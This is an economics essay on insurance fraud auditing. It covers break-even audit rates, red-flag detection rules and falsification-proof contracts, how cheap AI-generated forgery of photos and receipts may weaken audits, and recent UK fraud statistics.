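A payer that could choose the penalty would therefore make it very large and audit almost nobody. Townsend noted that in some versions of the model, a harsh enough penalty could bring the audit rate as close to zero as one likes. But private payers have limited power over B. Mookherjee and Png argue that a contract can set the penalty, while Boyer replies that the legal system punishes insurance fraud as it punishes other crimes, whatever the contract says.

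The top row of the table applies to many inflated claims, because an insurer that catches an exaggeration often still pays for the real damage. Without a further penalty, a driver who exaggerates a dent gains on average at any audit rate below 100%. Random audits can deter people from inventing a loss, but they can deter exaggeration only if it also carries a penalty.

Most people dislike risk, so a lower audit rate is enough to deter them. Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, give a general formula that allows for this. For someone with €20,000 and logarithmic utility, a common textbook description of risk aversion, the required rate falls from 20.4% to 17.8%. Conscience and any cost of forging the evidence lower it further. Unreliable audits raise it. If an audit misses one false claim in five, the payer must audit 25.5% of claims to deter a risk-neutral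 liar.

A payer may also misjudge how much a liar stands to gain. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) adds a safety margin by having the payer audit often enough that a liar loses at least a set amount on average. With a margin of €100, the audit rate for the €1,284 claim rises to 22.0%, which still deters a liar who stands to gain up to €100 more than the payer thought.

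How much a claimant gains by lying also depends on the rule for dividing the money. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) compares rules for dividing an estate that is too small to pay everyone in full. Suppose €100 is left for two creditors. One is owed €80, and the other is owed €40 but considers claiming €80. If the estate pays in proportion to the claims, the lie raises the smaller creditor's payment from €33 to €50. If it pays everyone equally, up to the amount each has claimed, the lie raises the payment only from €40 to €50, so fewer audits are needed to deter it. The paper proves that equal payment needs the fewest audits of any rule in a simple model where each claim is either high or low and audits are perfect.

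### Why an insurer may not keep auditing

Suppose an insurer announces that it will audit 20.4% of claims. If everyone believes it, nobody lies, so every audit costs €280 and finds nothing. The insurer then has a reason to stop auditing, and if customers expect it to stop, some of them will lie. Lang and Wambach point out that the announcement is therefore not credible unless the insurer has *commitment*, the ability to keep auditing at the announced rate even when individual audits lose money.

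Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, worked out what happens without it. An insurer that cannot commit audits only when an audit pays. If a share s of claims is false, an audit saves st on average and costs c, so it breaks even when

s = c / t.

At c = €280 and t = €1,284, that share is 21.8%. If more than 21.8% of claims were false, the insurer would audit every claim and lying would become unprofitable. If fewer were false, it would audit none and lying would spread. In equilibrium, 21.8% of claims are false and the insurer audits 20.4% of all claims, which leaves claimants indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

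Krawczyk (2009), in *The Role of Repetition and Observability in Deterring Insurance Fraud*, shows that an insurer offering the same policy would audit at essentially the same rate with or without commitment. For 1,000 genuine claims, an insurer with commitment makes 204 audits for about €57,000 and receives no false claims. Without commitment, it also receives 279 false claims. It makes 261 audits, catches 57 of the false claims and pays the other 222. Audits and false payouts together cost about €358,000, more than six times as much.

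Customers pay for this through their premiums. Picard found that honest customers are worse off when insurers cannot commit to an audit policy, and that their loss can be large enough to shut down the market.

At the European insurer, 8% of claims were false, far below the 21.8% at which a random audit breaks even. This suggests that many customers would not lie even when lying paid. If too few customers are willing to lie for the share to reach 21.8%, random audits lose money on average. An insurer that could not commit to audits in advance and had no red flags to guide them would then audit nobody, and the few customers willing to lie could do so without risk.

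Economists disagree about how well real insurers commit to an audit policy, and the existence of fraud can't show whether an insurer does. Boyer treats fraud as a sign that the simplest models with commitment rest on a false assumption, since nobody lies in them. But in Dionne and colleagues' model, where people differ in how much lying troubles them, even an insurer with full commitment may tolerate some fraud because stopping the least scrupulous claimants would take too many audits.

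An insurer can partly commit to auditing claims by giving the decision to somebody else. Picard suggests that insurers share an agency that pays for the audits, which would reduce each insurer's temptation to save money by skipping them. Melumad and Mookherjee studied the same problem for income tax in *Delegation as Commitment* (1989). They found that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment if it hands audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly visible totals.

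Reputation can also give an insurer a reason to keep auditing. In Krawczyk's model, an insurer deals with a long series of customers, who stop believing its threat to audit once they see it cut back. A patient insurer keeps auditing because the savings from stopping would not make up for the fraud that followed. This works if customers can see how often the insurer has audited. If they know only a few cases from the news or from friends, the insurer can cut back with few people noticing, and reputation gives it only part of the benefit. Krawczyk concludes that insurers should spend money on making their anti-fraud work visible.

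Bourgeon and Picard describe a source of commitment that customers will like less. An insurer that investigates a genuine claim may find grounds in the small print for paying less, such as a missing bill. These cuts make audits more profitable, so the insurer will keep auditing at lower levels of fraud. If it cuts the genuine claims it audits by 10% on average, the break-even share of false claims falls from 21.8% to 13.1%. If it cuts them by 21.8%, the cuts alone pay for the audits, and fraud can disappear. Bourgeon and Picard argue that customers gain on balance because less fraud means lower premiums. But they also show that an insurer that can fully commit to auditing should instead pay a bonus to honest customers it audits, so the cuts make sense only when the insurer can't make that commitment.

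### Choosing claims by red flags

In practice, insurers tend to investigate certain kinds of claim every time and pay the others without question. Dionne and colleagues showed how to reconcile this practice with random auditing. Each combination of red flags has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often it appears among false claims than among genuine ones. The insurer audits every claim whose ratio is above a threshold. This rule involves no randomness, but claimants don't fully control which flags their claims will raise, so an audit still seems random to them. Dionne and colleagues' main model assumes that liars cannot hide the flags at all.

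If deterrence doesn't matter, the threshold follows from the costs. When a share z of all claims is false, auditing a claim with likelihood ratio L pays if

L > (c / (t − c)) × ((1 − z) / z).

For the European insurer, L must be above about 3.2 for an audit to pay. A claim with that ratio has a 21.8% chance of being false. This is the same break-even share, c/t, as for random audits, but the insurer now applies it to each claim instead of to all claims together.

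To estimate the ratios, Dionne and colleagues compared files that claims handlers had sent to the insurer's investigators with a random sample of about 1,000 files that had raised no suspicion. Of the 857 files sent to the investigators, 673 contained established or suspected fraud. The strongest of the 13 flags were a fraud alert from an expert, an alert from an outside organisation, and falsified documents or duplicated bills. Weaker ones included a delay in reporting the accident. A single flag is often weak evidence of fraud, since about three-quarters of genuine claims raise at least one. The 13 flags can combine in 8,192 ways, and the insurer needs to know which combinations are unusual for an honest customer.

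In the baseline calibration, the best rule has a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 4%. It audits 9.23% of files, and 57.8% of those audits find fraud. On about 500,000 claims, the insurer would save roughly €21 million after paying for the audits, or 41% of what false claims were costing it.

The savings come almost entirely from choosing which claims to audit. Auditing claims at random would find fraud 8% of the time and recover about €103 on average for each €280 audit, while an audit of a red-flagged claim recovers about €742. Auditing all 500,000 claims would cost €140 million and stop €51 million of fraud, while auditing only the flagged ones costs about €13 million and stops €34 million. Flagged audits pay because checking for flags first rules out most honest customers, not because the investigation itself is cheaper or better. Checking for flags costs little once the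 insurer has a system for recording them.

Flags also help an insurer that can't commit. Schiller (2006), in *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*, found that such an insurer's audits become more effective when it can use a detection system to choose which claims to audit. The European insurer's rates suggest how large the effect could be. Without flags, auditing doesn't break even until 21.8% of claims are false. If the insurer audits only flagged claims, it breaks even once 1.7% of all claims are false, because false claims are much more common in the flagged group. With flags, an insurer acting purely for profit would therefore start auditing long before fraud became widespread.

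### Audits that lose money

The baseline calibration assumes that audits do not deter anyone. When Dionne and colleagues allow for deterrence, they find that the insurer should audit more claims, including some on which it expects to lose money. Suppose a claim has a 15% chance of being false. Auditing it saves €193 on average and costs €280, a loss of €87. But under the baseline rule, each false claim costs the insurer about €614 on average, because the insurer misses a third of them, paying €1,284 on each, and spends €280 investigating each of the others. The extra audits are therefore worthwhile if every seven of them deter at least one false claim.

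Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A manager who had to show a profit on each type of audit would drop the ones that lose money, which would weaken deterrence. Paying investigators a flat bonus for each fraud they find would cause the same problem, because they would concentrate on the groups of customers where fraud is easiest to find. The best policy accepts different success rates in different groups. Among the insurer's customers who had only third-party cover, 10.0% of claims were false, and the best rule would find fraud in 69.5% of audits. Among customers with fuller cover, 5.8% were false and the success rate would be 62.1%. The bonus should be larger where fraud is harder to find, so that investigators have a reason to audit both groups.

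The value of these loss-making audits depends on how strongly claimants respond to the risk of an audit. Dionne and colleagues could not measure that response, so they tried a range of assumptions. Claimants also have to know roughly how high the risk is. The model still works if they learn it by word of mouth, but an insurer that audits more and tells no one will gain little deterrence until the news spreads.

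The €21 million estimate may be too high for other reasons. Dionne and colleagues counted every file with suspected fraud as fraudulent and assumed that audits are always accurate. They also left out 55 sampled files that the insurer had considered clean but that turned out to contain some sign of fraud. Red flags are most likely to miss false claims of this kind, so the 67% detection rate is probably too high. The claims handlers had also chosen which files to send to the investigators, probably using some of the same flags that the researchers then tested. However, the estimate leaves out deterrence, which would add to the savings.

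### Which payouts are worth an audit

The break-even rule also gives a minimum payout. If a share s of the claims a payer selects for audit is false, an audit that costs c recovers its cost only when the payout is at least c/s. The table applies this to a €280 audit, using the red-flag rule and the tests of people and software described earlier.

| How the payer selects claims | False claims among all claims | False claims among those selected | Smallest payout that repays the audit |
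|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 2% | €14,000 |
| At random | 8% | 8% | €3,500 |
| People judging receipts | 2% | 12% | €2,420 |
| Best specialised detector, documents | 2% | 20% | €1,430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, receipts | 2% | 22% | €1,270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, receipts | 2% | 42% | €670 |
| Red flags of Dionne and colleagues | 8% | 58% | €480 |

At the European insurer's average payout of €1,284, a flag from Claude would barely justify an audit, and a flag from the best specialised detector would not. The rates come from tests on receipts and other documents, so a detector for photos of cars could do better or worse. Deterrence would lower all these thresholds, depending on how many people the audits discourage.

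Claude catches more fakes, but Gemini's threshold is about half as high because it flags fewer honest customers for investigation. A payer can also combine signals, such as a customer's suspicious history and a receipt that fails a software check. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two flags that are each five times as common among false claims as among honest ones would together be 25 times as common. That would raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 34%, enough to justify auditing any payout above roughly €830.

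Mid-sized claims can be better to audit than the largest ones. *The Impact of Auditing Strategies on Insurers' Profitability* simulated an insurer with a constant cost per audit and found that it should verify claims in the middle of the range. The lower limit follows from the fixed cost. The upper limit presumably depends on how the model distributes fraud across claim sizes, because if large claims were false as often as small ones, a €280 audit would become easier to justify as the payout grew.

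A €280 audit of a €40 refund loses money even if the claim is certain to be false, so choosing better which claims to audit isn't enough when the claims are small. If 2% of claims are false and the signal is as good as Gemini's, an audit of that refund would have to cost less than about €17 to pay for itself.

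## What happens to auditing when forgery becomes cheap

A €280 audit could never protect a €40 refund, but the refund was still protected because convincing fake evidence cost more than €40 to make. The rule p ≥ t / (t + B) leaves out this cost and so treats fake evidence as free. Adding the forging cost, f, shows which claims it protected.

### The audit rate with a forging cost

A dishonest claimant pays f whether or not the claim succeeds. Lying therefore gains nothing on average if

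(1 − p)t − pB − f ≤ 0,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (t − f) / (t + B).

When f is at least as large as t, the payer needs no audits. The table compares forging costs of €300 and €1, with an assumed penalty of €500 and an assumed audit cost of €280.

| Payout (t) | Audit rate needed, f = €300 | Audit rate needed, f = €1 | Extra audit cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 0% | 7.2% | €20 |
| €200 | 0% | 28.4% | €80 |
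| €300 | 0% | 37.4% | €105 |
| €1,284 | 55.2% | 71.9% | €47 |
| €5,000 | 85.5% | 90.9% | €15 |

Large claims already needed many audits and now need slightly more, while claims of up to €300 needed none and now need some. In euros, the audit bill rises most for claims near the old forging cost, which would also be the first to become worth forging if f fell gradually. Relative to the payout, it rises most for the smallest claims. To deter fake requests for €40 refunds, a shop would have to spend €20 on audits for every refund requested.

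Even that assumes the payer can commit to an audit policy in advance. A payer that audits only when it expects to save more than the audit costs will never spend €280 to check a claim for less than €280. When the forgery cost f was €300, this did little harm, because any claim too small to audit was also too small to be worth forging. With f at €1, claims between €1 and €280 are worth forging but too small to audit, so only the claimant's conscience prevents fraud.

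The cost of forgery also helped deter claim inflation, where the penalty is often close to zero. With B = 0, the required audit rate is 1 − f/t, where t is the extra money from the exaggeration. A driver who makes a €400 dent look like a €1,600 one gains €1,200. Auditing 75% of claims is enough to deter this if a convincing exaggeration costs €300, but the insurer has to audit 99.9% if it costs €1.

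Payers can try to push f back up. Zhang and colleagues found Chinese merchants and platforms asking for videos from several angles to make fakes harder to produce. If that adds €20 to the cost of a forgery, the required audit rate for a €40 refund falls from 7.2% to 3.5%. The benefit lasts only until generators can make such videos cheaply too, and the requirement also burdens honest customers, who have to film their damaged goods.

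A payer can also audit too much. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that judges applicants on features they can fake, and that chooses both its decision rule and how often to audit each feature. Audits are valuable when the firm would otherwise have to ignore a useful feature because too many people fake it. Once applicants gain nothing by faking, further audits deter nobody and only subject honest applicants to checks. The best policy is the least auditing that removes the gain from faking. The paper also finds that the firm prefers to deter faking with harsher penalties, while a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers to do so with more detection.

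### When the payer cannot audit

Models of costly state falsification have no audits, so only the cost of faking keeps claims honest. In the simplest case, each extra euro of claimed damage costs the same amount, k, to fake. A driver with real damage of x can claim x + z at a cost of kz. Honesty is the driver's best choice only if the larger claim pays at most kz more than the true one. Since this must hold for every x and z, the payment can rise by at most k for each extra euro claimed.

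If k is 30 cents, the insurer can pay at most €360 more for a €1,600 dent than for a €400 dent. If k is one cent, it can pay at most €12 more. The policy then pays nearly the same for every dent, so it gives little protection against an expensive one.

*Insurance design and arson-type risks* (Lauzier, 2024) proves a similar limit for people who inflate a claim by really destroying property. In its example, Bob has had a bicycle accident and considers damaging the bicycle further with a sledgehammer before photographing it. Each extra euro of damage costs him that euro plus some additional cost, β, so the payment can safely rise by up to 1 + β per euro of damage. Ordinary policies with a deductible, a share of the loss left to the customer or an upper limit all meet this condition. Someone who only edits the photo does no further damage to the bicycle, so the limit falls to the cost of faking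 each extra euro of damage. Full cover, which pays one more euro for each euro of damage, therefore gives Bob no reason to use the sledgehammer, but he can profit from editing the photo if faking a euro of damage costs him less than a euro.

Lauzier's argument shows why it is wasteful for an insurer to let people inflate their claims and charge a higher premium to cover it. Suppose a policy pays half of the claimed damage, accepts claims of up to €3,000, and each euro of fake damage costs 30 cents to produce. A driver with €1,600 of damage claims €3,000, receives €1,500, spends €420 on the fake and keeps €1,080. If the insurer simply paid €1,080 for the honest claim, the driver would be equally well off and the insurer would save €420, which it could pass on in a lower premium. Lauzier applies this change to every size of loss and shows that the best contract never tempts anyone to inflate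 a claim. That contract may also offer less cover than policyholders would get if they could commit to not inflating their claims.

The argument assumes that the cost of faking rises in proportion to the size of the lie. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021), which applies the argument to an entrepreneur who can inflate reported profits, notes that the limit on the slope is guaranteed only when costs are proportional. In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) found that the best contract may involve some falsification. Among contracts that prevent it, the best one is flat over one range and rises by less than one for one over another. According to Clausen's *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (2011), they found that preventing all falsification is best if the person is not too averse to risk, or if the cost of faking does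 not accelerate too sharply as the lie grows.

In *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, Crocker and Morgan (1998) studied insurance where the cost of exaggerating a claim rises faster as the exaggeration grows. Adding the first few euros costs almost nothing, so only paying the same amount for every loss would stop people from doing it. The best contract therefore tolerates exaggeration at nearly every level of loss. It still pays more for large losses than for small ones, because the real damage affects how much a claimant can plausibly ask for.

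For example, suppose that exaggerating a claim by z euros costs the driver z²/1,000 euros, and the insurer pays 80% of each claim. Drivers exaggerate until the next euro costs 80 cents to fake, which happens at €400 of exaggeration. If faking becomes ten times cheaper, they stop at €4,000. A photo of a small dent wouldn't support that much exaggeration, so the insurer would have to react well before it reached that level. To keep exaggeration at €400, the insurer would have to cut its payment from 80% of the claim to 8%. Cover shrinks as faking gets cheaper in this case too, although the insurer never eliminates exaggeration.

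Insurers seem to pay less where exaggeration is easier. Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, studied settlements for car accident injuries and found that insurers underpaid more on types of claim that were easier to exaggerate. Their model assumes that audits cannot deter fraud, and that the risk of lawsuits and bad-faith claims against the insurer limits how far it can underpay. The data predate image generators by more than two decades, and sore necks are harder to photograph than dents. But if image generators make dents as easy to exaggerate as sore necks, then by the same logic insurers would offer less for dents.

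Lenders face a version of this problem in which they must either approve or reject an applicant. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) looked for the best test when the person being tested can secretly falsify the input. Their main example is a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests. They found that the tester should set the pass mark above the real requirement. Applicants who meet the requirement but miss the pass mark then exaggerate a little to reach it, which does no harm because the tester wants to approve them anyway.

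How well this works depends on what it costs an unqualified applicant to fake a pass. Suppose approval is worth €1,000 to the applicant. If faking costs more than that, no unqualified applicant tries, and the test makes no mistakes. If faking costs €700 and guarantees a pass, the applicant gains €300 by doing it. To remove the incentive to fake, the test has to give unqualified applicants who don't fake a 30% chance of approval. If faking costs only €100, that chance has to rise to 90%.

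When faking costs little, the tester does better by reducing everyone's chances. It might approve applicants above the pass mark only 60% of the time, and it then needs to approve the unqualified applicant 50% of the time. Some good applicants fail, and passing is only weak evidence that an applicant is qualified. When faking is free, the two approval rates are equal and the test is worthless unless the tester has some way to detect falsification. No lender would announce that it approves applicants partly by chance, but the result applies to any decision that rests only on what the applicant submits.

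In one of Clausen's examples, an employer wants a worker to make an effort and sees one of three signals: bad news, good news that the worker could have counterfeited, or good news that nobody could counterfeit. The best contract pays a premium only for the third signal, so the worker earns no more for good news that could be counterfeit than for bad news. If every good signal can be counterfeited perfectly and for free, the employer offers no contract, even though nobody has committed fraud.

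Insurers, shops and lenders are some way from that extreme because they can still audit. How well they audit depends largely on whether they can tell which claims to check.

### Red flags that a liar can switch off

In an extension of their red-flag model, Dionne and colleagues let liars hide some of the flags. Each liar has some probability, s, of being able to switch off a given flag. The flag remains useful as long as

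(1 − s) × (its frequency among false claims) > its frequency among genuine claims.

If a flag, such as a smudged or incomplete receipt, appears on 20% of false claims and 5% of genuine ones, it is four times as common among false claims. If half of the people making false claims can avoid it, it is only twice as common. If more than three-quarters can, it becomes more common among genuine claims, so seeing it makes it more likely that the customer is honest.

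Dionne and colleagues prove that a red-flag rule is still the best policy as long as liars cannot hide too many flags. The insurer ranks combinations of flags by how common they are among the liars it faces, including those who can hide some flags. But hiding flags lowers the rule's detection rate at any given false alarm rate.

Cheap forgery threatens some of the 13 flags more than others. The most exposed are falsified documents or duplicated bills, reluctance to provide originals, and lack of clarity in describing the accident. A language model can write a clear account of a crash that never happened. Ferrara cites reports from 2025 of fake expense receipts that combined realistic wear and typography with altered metadata, which made visual review unreliable. Other flags, such as a policy bought shortly before the accident or an unusually high number of accidents, come from the insurer's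 own records, so a more convincing fake image does not hide them.

The effect on the European insurer's finances can be estimated from its published figures. The estimates below rework the calibration by Dionne and colleagues and are not results from their paper. If N is the number of claims, z the share that are false, and λ and μ the rule's detection and false alarm rates, then

saving = N[zλ(t − c) − (1 − z)μc].

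The first part is the money the insurer saves by auditing false claims, minus the cost of those audits. The second is the cost of auditing honest customers. With 500,000 claims, z = 8%, λ = 67% and μ = 4%, the saving is €21.8 million. Dionne and colleagues report €21 million, and the difference comes from rounding μ.

If liars learn to hide some flags and λ falls to 40%, the saving falls by half, to €10.9 million. Honest customers behave as before, so μ stays at 4% and the insurer still audits 18,400 of them, but it finds 16,000 false claims instead of 26,800. The saving disappears when λ falls to about 13%. At that point only 22% of audits find fraud, which is the break-even share c/t from the previous section.

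Any estimate of how far λ will fall is a guess. For it to drop to 40%, liars would have to hide several strong flags, and the flags from the insurer's own records would limit the fall. But the insurer's 67% was probably too high to begin with.

### More liars, and savings that look healthy

Cheaper forgery may also increase the number of people who lie. Part of what Dionne and colleagues call moral cost is practical, such as finding a garage willing to go along with the story. They also suggest that skill at hiding flags could be concentrated among the least scrupulous, because they gain most from learning it. A tool that needs no learning gives that skill to more scrupulous people, who would never have put in the work. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) predicts that easier access to generative tools will let more people carry out sophisticated fraud schemes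 that used to require specialised technical skills.

The expected gain from lying rises because forgery costs less and the flags catch fewer false claims. For a claimant with no conscience and a payout of €1,284, a penalty of about €185 is enough to make lying unprofitable when the forgery costs €300 and the flags catch 67% of false claims. When the forgery costs €1 and the flags catch 40%, the penalty has to be about €1,920. Any such claimant who faces a penalty between those amounts now gains by lying.

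Suppose the share of false claims rises from 8% to 12% while μ stays at 4%. The table shows how the insurer's annual figures change.

| Situation | False claims (z) | Detection rate (λ) | Audits that find fraud | Saving from audits | Fraud paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 67% | 59% | €21.8 million | €17.0 million |
| Weaker flags | 8% | 40% | 47% | €10.9 million | €30.8 million |
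| More liars | 12% | 67% | 70% | €35.4 million | €25.4 million |
| Both | 12% | 40% | 58% | €19.2 million | €46.2 million |

If both changes happen together, an insurer that looks only at its audit results may not notice. Its investigators find fraud in 58% of audits, down from 59%. They stop 24,000 false claims instead of 26,800, and audits still save about €19 million. But payouts on fraudulent claims rise from €17 million to €46 million, and the total cost of fraud and audits almost doubles, from €29.6 million to €57.9 million.

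The figures look healthy because the saving is measured against doing no audits. When more claims are false, each audit is more likely to find one, and this hides that the flags are missing more false claims. The success rate is misleading for the same reason. In the third row, where the only change is that more people lie, every figure from the investigation unit improves.

The insurer can see the losses only by auditing some claims that raised no suspicion. The share of unaudited claims that are false is 2.9% in the original situation and 7.9% after both changes. Auditing 1,000 of these claims at random would then cost €280,000 and find about 79 false ones instead of 29. The audits would lose money overall, so an insurer that judges its investigators by profit is unlikely to order them.

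A rise in the number of claims can also overwhelm the people who check them. In 2025 the open-source software project cURL was still paying rewards for reports of security flaws. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), about 20% of that year's submissions were AI-generated, and the share of all submissions that were valid fell to roughly 5%. AI can't be the whole explanation, since most of the invalid reports must have come from somewhere else. But reports had become easy to write while still taking a lot of work to check, and the maintainer considered dropping the rewards.

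According to the same paper, people keep checking only while the reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the gap in quality between the two, exceeds the cost of checking. As generated work improves, the gap narrows and people stop checking. This rule fits an adjuster looking at photos quite well, but it doesn't fit an audit, because an appraiser who visits the car will still find an undamaged door, however real the fake dent looks on a screen.

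### How robust the estimates are

The reworked figures hold several things fixed that would probably change, including the total number of claims. Keeping the total at 500,000 while the share of false claims rises to 12% means that 20,000 genuine claims vanish, which makes little sense. If the 460,000 genuine claims stay and the false ones are added to them, the results hardly change, with audits saving €20.0 million and the insurer paying out €48.3 million on false claims.

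An insurer would also adjust its rule for choosing claims to audit. With 12% of claims false instead of 8%, the likelihood ratio above which an audit saves more than it costs falls from about 3.2 to about 2.0, so the insurer should audit claims with more combinations of flags. Since it could keep the old rule, adjusting can only raise the saving above the figures in the table. But to find the new threshold, the insurer needs to know that fraud has risen and which flags have stopped working, and it can't learn either from its investigators' results. Dionne and colleagues allow for a fixed budget or number of investigators, which would force an insurer to leave some profitable audits undone. They identify how liars learn to conceal and insurers revise their flags over time as a subject for later research.

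The false alarm rate μ might rise as well. Honest customers brighten their photos and may let a chatbot write the description of the accident, so their claims could trigger flags designed for forgeries. If 8% of claims are false, each extra percentage point on μ costs the insurer about €1.3 million a year. If μ doubled to 8% while λ fell to 40%, the saving would be €5.8 million instead of €10.9 million.

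The estimates also assume that every audit finds the truth. An appraiser who inspects the car usually will, but an investigator who asks the claimant for more paperwork may just receive more forgeries. If audits miss one false claim in five, the saving in the last row of the table falls from €19.2 million to €13.0 million, and fraud paid out rises to €52.4 million. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for people who respond to them strategically, but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

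Claimants may also be able to make audits more expensive. In Bond and Crocker's *Hardball and the soft touch* (1997), policyholders can spend money on evasion that raises the insurer's cost of verifying a loss, in the hope of a larger settlement. The best contract discourages this partly by overpaying losses that are easy to monitor. Generative models could make such evasion cheap too, for instance by producing many plausible documents that someone has to check.

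AI could also reduce c. Once an insurer has access to a garage's records, a model can compare a repair invoice with them in seconds, though it doesn't reduce an appraiser's travel time. If the cost of an audit halved to €140, the saving in the last row would rise to €25.0 million. The break-even share of false claims would fall to 10.9%, so with 12% of claims false, even auditing claims at random would save slightly more than it cost. But the insurer would still pay out €46 million on fraudulent claims unless it used the cheaper audits to check claims it previously paid without question.

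## Fabricated evidence in insurance claims

Insurers publish totals for the fraud they catch, and several now report finding fake images. Those totals include only the false claims that somebody notices, and who could notice one depends on the type of claim.

### From notice to payment

A driver who has scraped a post starts a claim by describing what happened, by phone or in an app. A chatbot can write that description, and the insurer has no second driver's account to compare it with, as it would after a collision between two cars. The driver then sends photos of the damage, which can be generated or altered. An adjuster or a pricing program works out the repair cost without an inspection of the car.

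If the insurer sends the car to a repair shop, a mechanic can report that the dent is smaller than in the photos, or missing. If the insurer pays cash instead, perhaps nobody will inspect the car. Bigger claims also include invoices for repairs and hire cars, and medical reports if someone was hurt. An insurer can check these with the business that issued them, but a dishonest business would confirm its own false documents. Aviva, a large British insurer, reports a growing role for "professional enablers", who get involved in claims and help to inflate the costs.

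A home claim for a burst pipe begins in the same way, with a description and photos of the ceiling. But the householder also lists the belongings that the water ruined, with receipts. If the loss is large, the insurer may send a loss adjuster, who can inspect the ceiling but perhaps not a ruined rug, which the family may already have thrown out. After a burglary, the adjuster cannot inspect the missing goods at all. A car has a registration number and usually a service history, but most household goods appear in no register, so an insurer checking a claim for a stolen watch must rely mostly on its paperwork. The shop may confirm that it sold the watch, but not that the family still owned it on the day of the burglary.

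Debevoise lists checks that insurers can add, including a reference object in the photo to show scale, original documents sent by post, live video and more visits to inspect the damage. A visit is the slowest of these checks, but it is the only one in which someone from the insurer sees the damage in person.

### What British insurers caught

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) adds up the false claims that insurers detect in general insurance, which includes car, home and travel cover. It reported 98,400 cases worth £1.16 billion for 2024, up from 88,100 worth £1.14 billion in 2023. It counts lies on applications separately, and estimated that insurers stopped 684,800 of those in 2024. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, gives the ABI's figures for 2025 as 93,900 cases worth £1.34 billion.

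The counts change between releases. The consumer organisation Which? reported an earlier ABI count of 84,400 for 2023. Insurance Times' *With insurers continuing to detect over £1bn worth bogus claims* (2025) gives 81,100 for the same year, which must be a misprint of 88,100, because the article also describes the change to 98,400 as a 12% rise. For 2024, the Australian trade publication Insurance News gives 96,500, which is also the number implied by the 2.7% fall the ABI reported for 2025. The ABI's 14% rise in value implies a 2024 total of about £1.18 billion.

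| Year and version | Detected cases | Value | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, early count | 84,400 | £1.1 billion | £13,000 |
| 2023, revised | 88,100 | £1.14 billion | £12,900 |
| 2024, first release | 98,400 | £1.16 billion | £11,800 |
| 2024, implied by the 2025 release | 96,500 | £1.18 billion | £12,200 |
| 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |

The average value per case fell from about £12,900 in 2023 to £11,800 in 2024. Which?'s *6 legal ways to cut the cost of your insurance* also reports this fall. The number of cases rose by 10,300, but their total value rose by only £20 million. If the total value of the other cases stayed the same, the extra ones were worth about £2,000 each. One would expect this if cheap forgery had drawn in people who exaggerate a dent or invent a lost phone.

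The split by type of cover weakens this reading. In the early figures for each year, the average detected motor claim rose from £10,300 to £11,100 and the average property claim from £8,600 to £10,100. The whole fall came from other kinds of cover, where the average dropped from roughly £24,000 to £14,100. Many small travel claims could have caused that drop, but so could a few very large injury claims in 2023 with no equivalent in 2024. The ABI has since revised its 2023 totals, so the exact changes are uncertain. Still, the average did not fall in motor and property claims, where photos of damage matter most.

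The trend reversed in 2025, when the number of cases fell and the average rose to £14,300, the second highest on record after £14,600 in 2022. According to Hughes, this suggests that fraudsters are pursuing larger payouts. In motor insurance, the value of detected fraud rose from £576 million to £625 million, while the number of cases barely changed, from 51,700 to 51,900. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, found that the average number of motor policies in force rose by 4% that year, so the number of detected motor cases per policy seems to have fallen slightly, although their value per policy rose.

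If small opportunists did arrive in 2024, either many of them stopped in 2025 or insurers caught fewer of them. It is quite possible that insurers caught fewer, because the average value of reported cases depends on which claims insurers investigate. Suppose that 1,000 false claims are worth £14,000 each, another 1,000 are worth £600 each, and insurers catch half of each group. They report 1,000 cases worth £7.3 million, an average of £7,300. The next year the small false claims double to 2,000, and insurers move their investigators to the large ones, catching 70% of those and none of the small ones. They now report 700 cases worth £9.8 million, an average of £14,000. The average has nearly doubled and the number of reported cases has fallen, although the total number of false claims has risen by 50%.

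### Individual insurers and claim inflation

The insurers' own announcements are harder to compare because each insurer counts something different. Aviva uncovered more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. This was a record, but it was also the first total to include Direct Line, which Aviva had bought in July. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) covers the year to the end of September 2026, and more than half of Zurich's total was casualty fraud. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports suspected cases that appear to include fraud in buying policies, which would explain the low average value per case. According to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*, Admiral's total rose by 71% in a year, from £50.9 million.

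| Insurer | Period | What it counted | Cases | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | Suspect claims | 18,400 | £233 million | £12,700 |
| Zurich UK | Year to September 2026 | Casualty, motor and property claims | 4,359 | £109.3 million | £25,100 |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | Suspected cases, apparently including policy fraud | 34,200 | £174 million | £5,100 |
| Admiral | 2025 | Fraudulent claims | Not given | £86.8 million | – |

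Aviva and Admiral both report a rise in inflated claims. The value of motor fraud that Aviva detected, excluding Direct Line, rose by 39% in 2025 as fraudsters moved from staged collisions to exaggerated claims for damage, repair costs, hire cars and injuries. Its detected home insurance fraud rose by 15%, and often involved claims that were otherwise genuine. Admiral also links its own increase to exaggeration.

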